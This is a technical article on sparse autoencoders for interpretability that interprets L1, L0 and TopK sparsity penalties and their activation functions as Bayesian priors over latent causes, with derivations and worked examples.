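# Sparsity Penalties in Dictionary Learning Read as Priors over Latent Causes

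## Sparse autoencoders and the latent-cause model behind them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its input is an activation vector $x$, the list of $n$ numbers that the larger network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one patch of an image. Its output approximates $x$ with a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites early examples from a one-layer language model in which single directions had plain meanings such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

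Reading a language model's own neurons works less well because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, and features along those directions interfere little if few are present at once. This explanation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes as the view that concepts correspond to directions one can manipulate independently. The autoencoder also assumes this hypothesis.

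### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$, a list of $M$ numbers, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. A decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b,$$

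where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Each coordinate of the code is a latent, and each latent has one dictionary direction as its partner. The same team trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, over 40 billion tokens.

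Most latents are zero on any one input. The support is the set of non-zero latents, and L0 is the size of that set (or its average size over inputs). A latent's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it is non-zero, and its magnitude is its value on those inputs.

Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. When there are more latents than dimensions, many codes reconstruct the same $x$ equally well, so the autoencoder also needs a way to keep the code sparse. Four methods are common. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the loss. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each non-zero latent. It is used with the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero when its input falls below a learned threshold. A gated autoencoder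 uses one encoder path to determine which latents are non-zero and another to determine their magnitudes. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

Low error and a small L0 are not enough to pick out the right directions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a direction near every possible activation vector, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Some further criterion must favour one explanation of the activations over another. How much this matters depends on the use. Peng and colleagues review evaluations in which sparse autoencoders lose to simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts that the researcher has named in advance, and argue that the autoencoders' strength lies in finding concepts nobody has named yet.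 A search for unnamed concepts has no labels to check against, so whatever the sparsity device favours ends up in the findings unchecked.

### Activations as the product of hidden causes

One way to say what a sparsity device favours is to write down a model of how activation vectors could have come about, and then to ask which code is most plausible under that model. The standard choice is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon.$$

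Here the entries of $z$ are the values of hidden causes, $D$ holds the direction along which each cause acts, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. (The offset $b$ can be subtracted from $x$ beforehand, so the argument ignores it.) A cause is a true factor in this assumed process. A latent in a trained autoencoder may match a cause, part of one, or a blend of several.

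The noise can look like a nuisance, but the probabilistic reading needs it. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes, noise is what turns an approximate equation into a likelihood. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed $x$ for a given code:

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A code that reconstructs $x$ closely has a high likelihood. The likelihood falls more steeply with reconstruction error when the noise scale $\sigma$ is smaller.

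The prior $p(z)$ is the probability distribution assumed for the code before anyone sees $x$. A sparse prior gives most of its probability to codes with few large entries. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over codes once $x$ is known:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(x \mid z)\, p(z).$$

An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than $x$ has dimensions, so it can represent one data point in many ways. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, an early paper on the subject, argues that the prior removes this redundancy because it specifies how probable each representation is. The paper was responding to critics who had objected to overcomplete dictionaries because of the redundancy.

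The posterior is a whole distribution, while an autoencoder returns a single code, so something has to summarise it. The MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the code at which the posterior density is highest,

$$z_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_z \; p(x \mid z)\, p(z).$$

The posterior mean is the average of all codes weighted by posterior probability, $\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = \int z\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$, and it has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. It can differ greatly from the MAP estimate. A MAP estimate can contain exact zeros, whereas an entry that is zero in some codes and positive in others has a positive average. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, gives this as the reason for using the MAP estimate in sparse coding, which aims for a code with many entries at exactly zero.

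### Sparse coding of natural images

The model predates its use on language models by almost thirty years. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short, oriented edges at particular places. They conjectured that any natural image consists of a few elements from a large set, and that a code exploiting this would learn elements resembling the stimuli the cells respond to most strongly. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of learned basis functions (the dictionary) and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each coefficient $z_i$. The penalties they tried included $|z_i|$ and $\log(1 + z_i^2)$. For each patch, they first solved for the best coefficients, then adjusted the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining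 error.

After about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16-pixel patches, nearly all of the 192 basis functions were localised, oriented and selective for spatial scale, much like the cells. The distribution of the coefficients had also become more sharply peaked at zero. Its kurtosis, a measure of peakedness and heavy tails, was 20, compared with 7 for the random starting functions.

Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images bear more directly on the question of priors, because the true causes were known. They built the images from single pixels, gratings, or overlapping wave-like patches. In the pixel images, each pixel was active independently of the others, with a strength that followed an exponential distribution. The algorithm recovered the elements in all three cases. It used the penalty $-e^{-z^2}$, which doesn't correspond to an exponential distribution, and the other penalties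 gave the same results. So in clean data with independent sparse causes, the exact shape of the penalty seems to matter little. This may not hold for activations, where nobody controls how the causes behave.

The 1996 paper notes only in a figure caption that the penalty can be interpreted as the negative log of a prior if the coefficients are independent. Olshausen (1996) worked out this interpretation in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, crediting the observation to Harpur and Prager. With Gaussian noise, the squared error is the negative log likelihood up to scale. If the prior is a product of identical factors proportional to $e^{-\beta S(z_i)}$, where $S$ is the penalty function and $\beta$ its strength, the penalty term is the negative log prior up to the same scale. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty therefore gives the MAP code.

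Learning the dictionary is harder to justify in these terms. Ideally, one would choose the $D$ that makes the observed images most probable, but this requires an intractable integral over every code that could have produced each image. Olshausen replaced the integral with the maximum value of its integrand, and thought this reasonable when the noise is small. However, *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* lists a tendency to break down at low noise among the approximation's drawbacks. The basis functions also grow without bound unless constrained, because the longer they are, the smaller the coefficients and hence the penalty can be. Olshausen and Field therefore controlled the basis functions' lengths during training, a step that Olshausen called "rather ad hoc".

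In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) then considered the case that matters most for autoencoders, a dictionary with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements overlap, and sparsity means that only those needed for a given input are active. Sparse autoencoders inherit this model with two changes. Their latents are usually non-negative because of the ReLU, whereas the image coefficients could take either sign. They also compute each input's code in a single pass through a trained encoder instead of solving for the best code, so their codes only approximate the MAP estimate.

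### One convention for the objective

Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior and dropping the terms that don't depend on $z$ leaves

$$F(z) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(z).$$

This is the convention from here on: half the squared error divided by the noise variance, plus the negative log prior. The code that minimises $F$ is the MAP estimate. Papers on sparse autoencoders normally write the loss differently, as $\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$, where $R$ is the penalty. To get from one to the other, suppose that $-\log p(z) = \beta R(z)$ plus a constant, and multiply $F$ by $2\sigma^2$. The minimum stays where it was, and

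$$\lambda = 2\sigma^2 \beta.$$

Olshausen gives the same relation. (When a penalty really does define a prior, and when it merely looks like one, needs an argument of its own.)

The relation shows that $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine the prior. An L1 penalty on non-negative latents, for example, corresponds to an exponential prior with mean $1/\beta$. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and the noise standard deviation is 1, then $\beta = 0.2$ and the prior mean is 5. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the same $\lambda$ gives $\beta = 0.05$ and a prior mean of 20.

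Differences in notation can hide constant factors relating the penalty to the prior. Lubana and colleagues pair the usual loss with a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(z)}$, which is correct if the noise variance is one half. If code averages the squared error over the $n$ coordinates instead of summing it, its penalty coefficient must be multiplied by $n$ before the formula applies.

### What a prior has to specify

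Any prior over codes answers three questions, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The prior may assume that every cause fires at the same rate, or it may let the rates differ. Some priors give zero probability to a cause being exactly absent.

The distribution of a cause's magnitudes on the inputs where it is present describes how strongly it fires. A prior that favours weak magnitudes will lower the estimates of strong ones.

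If the prior is a product of one factor per cause, the causes are independent before $x$ is seen, so learning that one is present does not change the probability of any other. Lubana and colleagues show that the ordinary training objective also assumes independence between inputs, since it treats the codes of successive tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

Early work on sparse coding considered alternatives to the simplest priors. Olshausen suggested giving each coefficient its own $\beta_i$ and fitting it to the data, but warned that with the approximation to the integral, the fit could drift towards flat priors because they permit perfect reconstruction. For images, where no linear code makes the coefficients fully independent, he proposed priors that include dependence between pairs. Olshausen and Millman, in *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, later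 used one narrow distribution for inactive coefficients and one or more wide ones for active ones.

### A running example

We can compare most of these choices using a single cause. Let its direction $d$ have length 1 and the noise have standard deviation 1. The cause is present on 1% of inputs. When present, its magnitude follows an exponential distribution with mean 5, so about 18% of the magnitudes are smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

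With only one direction, all the evidence about the cause sits in one number, the projection $s = d \cdot x$, which equals the cause's value plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The squared error splits accordingly,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zd\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - z)^2 + \text{a term without } z,$$

and if reconstruction were all that counted, the best value would be $z = s$.

Suppose that $s = 3$. This projection is about 25 times as probable when the cause is present as when it is absent, but absence is 99 times as probable beforehand, so the posterior probability that the cause is present is only about 20%. If the cause is present, its most probable magnitude is 2.8, slightly below the projection because the exponential distribution favours smaller values. The posterior mean, which averages over both possibilities, is 0.57. This estimate minimises expected squared error but describes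 neither possibility well, since the cause is probably absent and, if present, is probably much stronger than 0.57. At $s = 5$, the cause is present with probability 99.8%, so the posterior mean of 4.79 is close to the most probable magnitude of 4.8.

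## When a sparsity penalty can be read as a prior

With Gaussian noise and a fixed dictionary $D$, getting from a prior to a penalty takes one step. Suppose that the code has a prior of the form

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{C}\, e^{-\beta R(z)}, \qquad C = \int e^{-\beta R(z)}\, dz.$$

The constant $C$ makes the total probability equal to one. In the objective $F$, this prior contributes $\beta R(z) + \log C$, and $\log C$ is the same for every code. The MAP code therefore minimises the usual loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$ as before. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* states this result as a proposition about codes under a fixed dictionary.

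People who work with sparse autoencoders usually need to go the other way. They have a loss and want to know what it assumes. That inference needs four premises:

1. The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance in every coordinate and on every input.
2. The penalty is the negative log of a proper distribution, so $C$ is finite.
3. The code that the autoencoder reports is the MAP estimate.
4. Maximising jointly over the dictionary and the codes finds the dictionary that fits the model best.

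### What the squared error assumes about noise

In this model, noise is whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained. For a trained autoencoder, this noise includes any cause without its own direction in the dictionary, so there is little reason to expect equal noise in all directions. *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) allows for unequal noise by weighting the squared error by the inverse of the noise covariance, which the ordinary loss does not do.

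Assuming the wrong noise variance can greatly inflate a latent's inferred value. Suppose the noise along a latent's direction has standard deviation 3, the loss assumes 1, and the latent has an exponential prior with mean 5. A projection of 3 is then only one standard deviation of noise. Minimizing the loss gives the latent a value of 2.8, whereas the MAP value under the correct noise variance is 1.2.

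The noise may also differ between inputs, and a single $\lambda$ then amounts to a different prior at each noise level.

### Penalties with no distribution behind them

The L1 penalty on non-negative latents passes the second test, since $\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta z}dz = 1/\beta$. The penalty $\log(1+z^2)$, which Olshausen and Field tried on images, gives a density proportional to $(1+z^2)^{-\beta}$, which has a finite integral only if $\beta$ is above one half. They also tried $-e^{-z^2}$, which levels off for large $z$, so the would-be density never falls to zero and its integral is infinite. Training with this penalty still recovered the true elements of their artificial images, because finding the best code doesn't require $C$.

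An L0 penalty has the same problem and one more. It adds a fixed amount $\eta$ to the negative log prior for each non-zero latent, regardless of its magnitude, so the implied density is flat all the way to infinity. Also, a single point has no width, so an ordinary density gives no probability to a latent being exactly zero. *Finite sample posterior concentration in high-dimensional regression* (2012) accordingly describes the sparsity assumption of compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) as an improper prior, meaning one that isn't a probability distribution. Capping the magnitudes and giving zero a positive probability of its own fixes both problems, but neither the cap nor the probability at zero appears in the loss.

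An improper prior can still have a well-defined best code, but firing rates, averages and probabilities under it may not exist. The normalising constant also matters as soon as someone lets training adjust the strength of the penalty. For $M$ non-negative latents with an L1 penalty, the full negative log prior is

$$\beta \sum_i z_i - M \log \beta.$$

If the second term is missing, training can lower the loss by shrinking $\beta$ to zero. When the term is included, the best $\beta$ for a given set of codes is the reciprocal of the average latent value.

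### The priors that Lubana and colleagues assign

Lubana and colleagues worked backwards from the losses of four common autoencoders to a prior for each. In most cases the prior describes three successive draws: how many latents are active, which ones they are, and how strong each one is. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch and lets the number vary between inputs.)

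| Autoencoder | How many are active | Which ones | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | No separate draw | No separate draw | Every latent independently follows the same Laplace distribution |
| TopK | Exactly $K$ | All sets of $K$ latents equally probable | Independent and uniform between 0 and a bound $\kappa$ |
| BatchTopK | Random, with mean $K$ | All sets of the drawn size equally probable | Independent and uniform between 0 and $\kappa$ |
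| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | Random, with no constraint on the mean | All sets of the drawn size equally probable | Independent and uniform between 0 and $\kappa$ |

The derivation drops the requirement that the encoder produce the codes, because that requirement depends on $x$ and a prior can't. This is reasonable as a definition of the prior, but it leaves open whether the encoder finds the best code under that prior. The derivation also doesn't specify the noise variance or limit the lengths of the dictionary directions, so "Laplace" describes the prior's shape but not its scale. For non-negative latents, the shape is exponential.

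The bound $\kappa$ is a more substantial addition. Nothing in the TopK, BatchTopK or L0 losses limits a latent's magnitude, but a uniform distribution has to end somewhere, and Lubana and colleagues introduce $\kappa$ as an "appropriate" constant. For the L0 penalty, the choice of $\kappa$ changes how often the prior expects a cause to be present. Give exact absence a weight of 1, and give each unit of magnitude up to $\kappa$ a weight of $e^{-\eta}$. The probability that a latent is active is then

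$$\frac{\kappa e^{-\eta}}{1 + \kappa e^{-\eta}}.$$

With $\eta = 6.9$, this is about 1% if $\kappa = 10$ and about 9% if $\kappa = 100$, although the loss is the same in both cases.

The BatchTopK entry is also inconsistent. A constraint on the average number of active latents, when turned into a penalty, adds the same amount for every active latent, as an L0 penalty does. The prior in the appendix instead contains the absolute difference between the number of active latents and $K$, so it penalizes ten too few as much as ten too many. Both versions penalize all sets of active latents of the same size equally, but they imply different amounts of variation in that size between inputs.

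*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) attaches a different prior to the same kind of autoencoder. Under this prior, a latent's value is the sum of a random number of contributions. The number follows a Poisson distribution, the strength of each contribution follows a gamma distribution, and the latent is absent when the number is zero. Finding the MAP code would require a search over all possible supports. The paper treats an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents as an approximation to that search, and concedes that this in effect replaces the prior with a hard limit on how many latents are active. The prior with uniform magnitudes is closer to the loss, which contains no magnitude term, but the loss doesn't rule out the Poisson-gamma prior as a starting point.

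These gaps matter less for how Lubana and colleagues use the table. Their claim that the ordinary objective treats tokens as independent requires only that the penalty be a sum over tokens, whatever its shape.

### One penalty, several Bayesian readings

Choosing a single code from a posterior requires a loss function, which specifies how bad each error is. The MAP estimate is the best choice if all wrong answers are equally bad. For continuous values, an answer counts as correct if it is within a very small distance of the true value. The posterior mean is the best choice under squared error. A penalty may therefore reflect a choice of loss function as well as a prior, and how much is due to each can't be determined from the penalty alone.

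Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that when the observation is the unknown plus Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. The penalty generally differs from the negative log of the prior.

The running example of a single cause has this form, and the argument is short there. Let $m(s)$ be the posterior mean for projection $s$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The slope of $m$ equals the posterior variance, which is positive, so $m$ always increases with $s$. Each value $z$ that $m$ can take therefore comes from exactly one projection, $m^{-1}(z)$. Now define a penalty $\varphi$ through its slope,

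$$\varphi'(z) = m^{-1}(z) - z.$$

The derivative of $\tfrac12(s-z)^2 + \varphi(z)$ with respect to $z$ is then $m^{-1}(z) - s$. This is negative for $z$ below $m(s)$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $z = m(s)$, the posterior mean.

This penalty bears little resemblance to the prior. The prior has 99% of its probability at exactly zero, and over the positive values its negative log rises at a constant slope of 0.2. The slope of $\varphi$ instead falls as the magnitude grows. A projection of $s = 3$ has a posterior mean of 0.57, so the slope of $\varphi$ at 0.57 is 2.43. At $s = 4$ the posterior mean is 3.32 and the slope is 0.68, and at $s = 5$ they are 4.79 and 0.21. Read as a negative log prior, $\varphi$ would imply a distribution that falls steeply through the weak magnitudes and then flattens.

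Gribonval and Machart extended the result to $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, including dictionaries with more directions than $x$ has dimensions. With such dictionaries, many penalties give the same posterior mean, so a penalty corresponds even less closely to a particular prior.

### Why an L1 solution is never a posterior mean

Not every penalty has a reading of this kind. With one direction of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the L1 solution for a non-negative latent is

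$$\hat z = \max(0,\, s - \beta).$$

Every projection up to $\beta$ gives the same answer, zero. The posterior mean increases with $s$ everywhere, so it can't stay constant over a range of projections, whatever the prior. (The only exception is a prior that is certain of the value in advance.)

The same reasoning works for a full dictionary. The L1 solution is the all-zero code whenever $d_i \cdot x \le \sigma^2\beta$ for every direction $d_i$, which holds for all small enough activation vectors. An L0 penalty also gives many small activation vectors the all-zero code. Gribonval and Machart prove that different activation vectors have different posterior means if the dictionary has full rank and the prior doesn't confine the code to a lower-dimensional plane. Under those conditions, neither penalty's solution can be the posterior mean for every activation vector.

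Gribonval's argument for the simpler denoising case relies on smoothness. A penalty that yields a posterior mean has derivatives of every order, but the absolute value has a kink at zero. In the two-page summary *Reconciling “priors” and “priors” without prejudice?* (2012), Gribonval concludes that sparse penalties are necessarily suboptimal under squared error.

In practice the difference can be small. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) computes the penalties that give the posterior mean under two spike-and-slab priors, which combine a positive probability of zero with a Gaussian or Laplace distribution over the other values. Both penalties look spiky around zero but are differentiable everywhere. In the running example, the posterior mean is 0.0016 at $s = 0$ and 0.045 at $s = 2$, and both round to zero at one decimal place. But an autoencoder that reported posterior means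 would have every latent at least slightly active on every input, so a researcher would need a cut-off to decide which latents fired.

### Whether L1 implies a belief in Laplace causes

Gribonval's results imply that many smooth penalties have two candidate readings, as MAP estimation with one prior or as a posterior mean with another, but that an L1 penalty cannot be read as a posterior mean. This might seem to strengthen the claim that anyone who uses an L1 penalty believes that causes follow a Laplace distribution.

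The zeros in a MAP estimate depend on both the prior and the choice to report the posterior mode. A Laplace prior gives zero probability to a cause being exactly absent. Someone who believed that prior and wanted small squared errors would report the posterior mean, which would contain no zeros. A belief that most causes are absent calls for a different prior, one with positive probability at zero. Both *Discussion* (2008), a comment on penalised likelihood, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) say that exact sparsity in a Bayesian model requires this.

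A penalty also doesn't necessarily work best on unknowns drawn from the matching prior. Gribonval and Machart describe the idea that L1 works best on Laplace-distributed unknowns as a myth and cite a counterexample. When the unknowns are drawn independently from a Laplace distribution and observed through a random Gaussian matrix, plain least squares does better than L1 or any other sparse method unless the number of measurements is at least about 15% of the number of unknowns. This happens because independent Laplace draws are not very sparse. None is exactly zero, and the smallest 90% in magnitude carry about 40% of the total squared magnitude.

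An autoencoder with eight times as many latents as activation dimensions has a ratio of 12.5%, below the threshold. The threshold may not apply to autoencoders, because their learned directions aren't random and their latents are non-negative. Still, it suggests that if causes were Laplace-distributed, an L1 autoencoder might be a poor way to find them.

L1 can also succeed when the Laplace prior attributed to it is wrong. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (Starck, Donoho and colleagues, 2013) responds to cosmologists who objected to using L1 to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background. Under the standard theory, the map's coefficients are Gaussian, and the critics took the use of L1 to imply that they are Laplace-distributed. The paper points to compressed sensing, where L1 can exactly recover a signal whose entries are mostly zero, even though a Laplace prior is plainly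 wrong for such a signal.

They also rejected the assumption that MAP estimates should be distributed like the prior. Even when a Gaussian prior is correct, the estimates' covariance differs from the prior's. Similarly, if a cause were always present and its magnitude followed an exponential distribution with mean 5, the matching L1 estimate would still be zero on about 9% of inputs at a noise level of 1. So the shape of a histogram of latent values from a trained autoencoder can't by itself confirm or refute the prior. One would have to work out how the estimates should be distributed under that prior and compare the histogram with that distribution.

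*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) "essentially non-Bayesian" because the full posterior under the Laplace prior is "a useless object". To push coefficients to zero, $\beta$ must be very large, and the prior then can't distinguish small coefficients from substantial ones. The posterior mode may be a good estimate while the rest of the distribution is misleading. This is a reason to distrust any uncertainty estimates computed from the prior implied by an autoencoder's L1 penalty, even if the codes are useful.

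### Long directions and small codes

The argument so far held the dictionary $D$ fixed, but training changes it. Joint training uses Olshausen's shortcut of maximising $p(x \mid z, D)\,p(z)$ over the code $z$, whereas computing the dictionary's likelihood requires integrating that product over all codes. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) still uses this shortcut, deriving an L1 penalty and an additional storage penalty from joint MAP estimation, with the dictionary as a parameter that has no prior.

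The simplest difference between the two criteria is scale. Doubling a direction's length and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the latent's L1 penalty. With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.8 for a latent of 4 on a direction of length 1, 0.4 for a latent of 2 on a direction of length 2, and 0.008 for a latent of 0.04 on a direction of length 100. If nothing limits the lengths, training can make the penalty arbitrarily small without making any latent inactive.

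The likelihood doesn't have this loophole. Let a direction have length $c$, and let $a = cz$ be the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. If $z$ has an exponential prior with rate $\beta$, then $a$ has an exponential distribution with rate $\beta/c$, and its negative log density is

$$\frac{\beta a}{c} + \log c - \log\beta.$$

The term $\log c$ penalises longer directions, because a longer direction spreads the prior's probability over a wider range of contributions and makes each of them less probable. This term doesn't appear in joint maximisation, which uses the density of $z$. The table is for a cause that is always present, with contributions that average 5, and leaves out the noise and the constant $-\log\beta$.

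| Length of the direction | Average latent value | L1 cost alone | L1 cost plus $\log c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The L1 penalty keeps falling as the dictionary direction gets longer. The likelihood is highest at length 1, where the average latent value equals the prior's mean of 5.

The usual remedy is to give every direction length 1, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* and Starck and colleagues do. Another is to weight each latent by the length of its direction, so that the penalty becomes $\sum_i z_i\|d_i\|$. The latent of 4 on a direction of length 1 and the latent of 2 on a direction of length 2 then receive the same penalty. Both remedies make the penalty measure the size of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction, which has the same units as the activations.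 Without one of them, an L1 coefficient gives no information about the expected strength of causes under the prior.

The scale of the activations also matters. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 and the L1 term by 10, so $\lambda$ has to be ten times as large to keep the same codes up to scale. Lengthening the dictionary vectors doesn't lower an L0 penalty, because the number of active latents stays the same. The bound $\kappa$ still has no meaning until the vectors' lengths are fixed.

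Joint maximisation with a norm constraint still differs from maximum likelihood, because the constraint sets the dictionary's scale by convention, whereas maximum likelihood would fit it to the data. The integral over codes is also larger when many codes near the best one explain $x$ almost as well. When two latents are clearly active and their directions have length 1 and cosine $\rho$, this adds a factor of roughly $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which joint maximisation leaves out. The factor is 1 for perpendicular directions and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. A dictionary with a lower training loss can therefore make the activations less probable. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* instead treats the dictionary as part of a probabilistic model of the data and approximates the integral. Some newer autoencoders train on a full posterior for similar reasons.

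### Ranking explanations without believing the prior

Starck and colleagues defend L1 without assuming a distribution over the coefficients. They argue that the penalty only favours solutions with few large coefficients, and is suitable if the coefficients, sorted by size, fall off quickly. Choosing a penalty doesn't require a model of the coefficients either. For penalties of the form $|z|^q$, *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2017) notes that cross-validation could select $q$ and the penalty strength together, based on how well the fitted model predicts held-out data.

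This defence is harder to apply to sparse autoencoders. Starck and colleagues knew their dictionary in advance, and the theorems they rely on give conditions under which L1 finds the right coefficients for a known measurement process. An autoencoder has to learn its directions, and the penalty influences which ones it learns. Predicting new activations well doesn't show that the directions are right either, since different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well.

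A penalty ranks explanations in the same order as the corresponding prior would, whether or not anyone holds that prior. The ranking is easiest to see when the penalty's weight is very small. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that minimising the loss of an idealised autoencoder with an L0 penalty then selects, among perfect reconstructions, the one with the fewest non-zero latents on average. The penalty here only affects the choice between explanations that fit equally well.

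L0 and L1 penalties can rank the same two codes in opposite orders. Suppose that a dictionary of unit-length directions offers two exact reconstructions of the same activation vector. One uses two latents, each with value 5, whose directions are about 139 degrees apart and partly cancel. The other uses three latents, each with value 2, on perpendicular directions. The L0 penalty is lower for the first code because it has fewer active latents. The L1 penalty is lower for the second because its values sum to 6, while those of the first sum to 10. With $\beta = 0.2$, the prior corresponding to L1 gives the three-latent code 2.2 times the density of the two-latent code. A researcher who trains with L1 applies this preference even if she is sure that most causes are absent most of the time.

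## What the activation function contributes

A penalty acts on codes only during training, when it shapes the encoder's weights. After training, the encoder computes each code in a single pass, and its activation function sets entries to zero by a rule separate from the penalty. Reading the penalty as a prior assumes that the autoencoder outputs the MAP code, so this rule must be consistent with the penalty.

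The basic TopK loss contains no sparsity penalty, so any prior has to come from the activation function. A plain ReLU only removes negative values, so the L1 penalty has to supply the preference for small codes.

### From a penalty to an encoder

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common activation functions from penalties. They use the proximal operator, which for a penalty $r$ is

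$$\mathrm{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v \; \tfrac12\|v-u\|^2 + r(v).$$

The result is a compromise between staying close to $u$ and keeping the penalty low. It is also the MAP estimate of $v$ when $u$ equals $v$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and $v$ has a prior proportional to $e^{-r(v)}$.

Finding the best code for a whole dictionary is harder, because several directions contribute to the same activation vector. The proximal gradient method approaches it in repeated steps. With a noise variance of 1 and a penalty $\beta R(z)$, each step replaces the current code $z$ with

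$$\mathrm{prox}_{\mu\beta R}\big(z + \mu D^\top(x - b - Dz)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. The difference $x - b - Dz$ is the part of the activation vector that the current code leaves unexplained, and $D^\top$ projects it onto every dictionary direction. With an L1 penalty and a small enough $\mu$, the steps converge on the MAP code. With an L0 penalty they can get stuck at a code that beats only its near neighbours.

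Starting from the all-zero code with $\mu = 1$, the first step gives

$$z = \mathrm{prox}_{\beta R}\big(D^\top(x-b)\big).$$

This already has the form of an encoder, a linear map followed by a thresholding rule. Zhu and colleagues replace $D^\top$ and $-D^\top b$ with a learned matrix and offset, which training can adjust to make up for some of the missing steps.

Their Lemma 1 gives the proximal operators of three penalties, all restricted to non-negative latents. Here $u_i$ is the linear map's output for latent $i$.

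| Penalty | Effect on $u_i$ | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| L1: $\beta$ times the sum of the latents | Subtracts $\beta$, then sets negative results to zero | ReLU shifted by $\beta$ |
| L0: $\eta$ for each non-zero latent | Keeps $u_i$ unchanged if it is at least $\sqrt{2\eta}$, otherwise sets it to zero | JumpReLU |
| Zero for up to $k$ non-zero latents, infinite for more | Keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest and any negative ones to zero | TopK |

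The proofs are short. For L1, the slope of $\tfrac12(z-u)^2 + \beta z$ is zero at $z = u - \beta$. For L0, keeping a latent adds $\eta$ to the objective and dropping it adds $u^2/2$, and these are equal when $u = \sqrt{2\eta}$. With a limit of $k$ active latents, dropping a latent again adds $u^2/2$, so dropping the smallest ones adds the least.

The lemma does not require a penalty to be used with its own activation function at the matching strength. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty weight may differ between the loss and the encoder in practice. For example, a JumpReLU threshold of 3 matches a penalty of 4.5 per active latent. If the penalty in the loss is 2 instead, the encoder drops latents with values between 2 and 3 that the penalty would have kept.

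The mismatch is harder to see with a ReLU because the learned offset absorbs the shift. Each latent has its own offset, so applying the lemma to the offsets would give each latent a different $\beta$, while the loss has one $\beta$ for all of them. Zhu and colleagues take the unshifted ReLU to mean an L1 weight close to zero, and suggest that this explains why JumpReLU and TopK perform better. But they note in their own proof that an offset has the same effect as the shift. We therefore can't infer the strength of the L1 preference from the activation function alone, and their explanation looks weak.

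### Causes with two poles

All three penalties in the lemma rule out negative values. Read as priors, they give zero probability to a cause that can push the activations in both directions along one line. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have this form, such as male versus female or positive versus negative sentiment, and that a non-negative autoencoder has to split each one between two latents with opposite directions.

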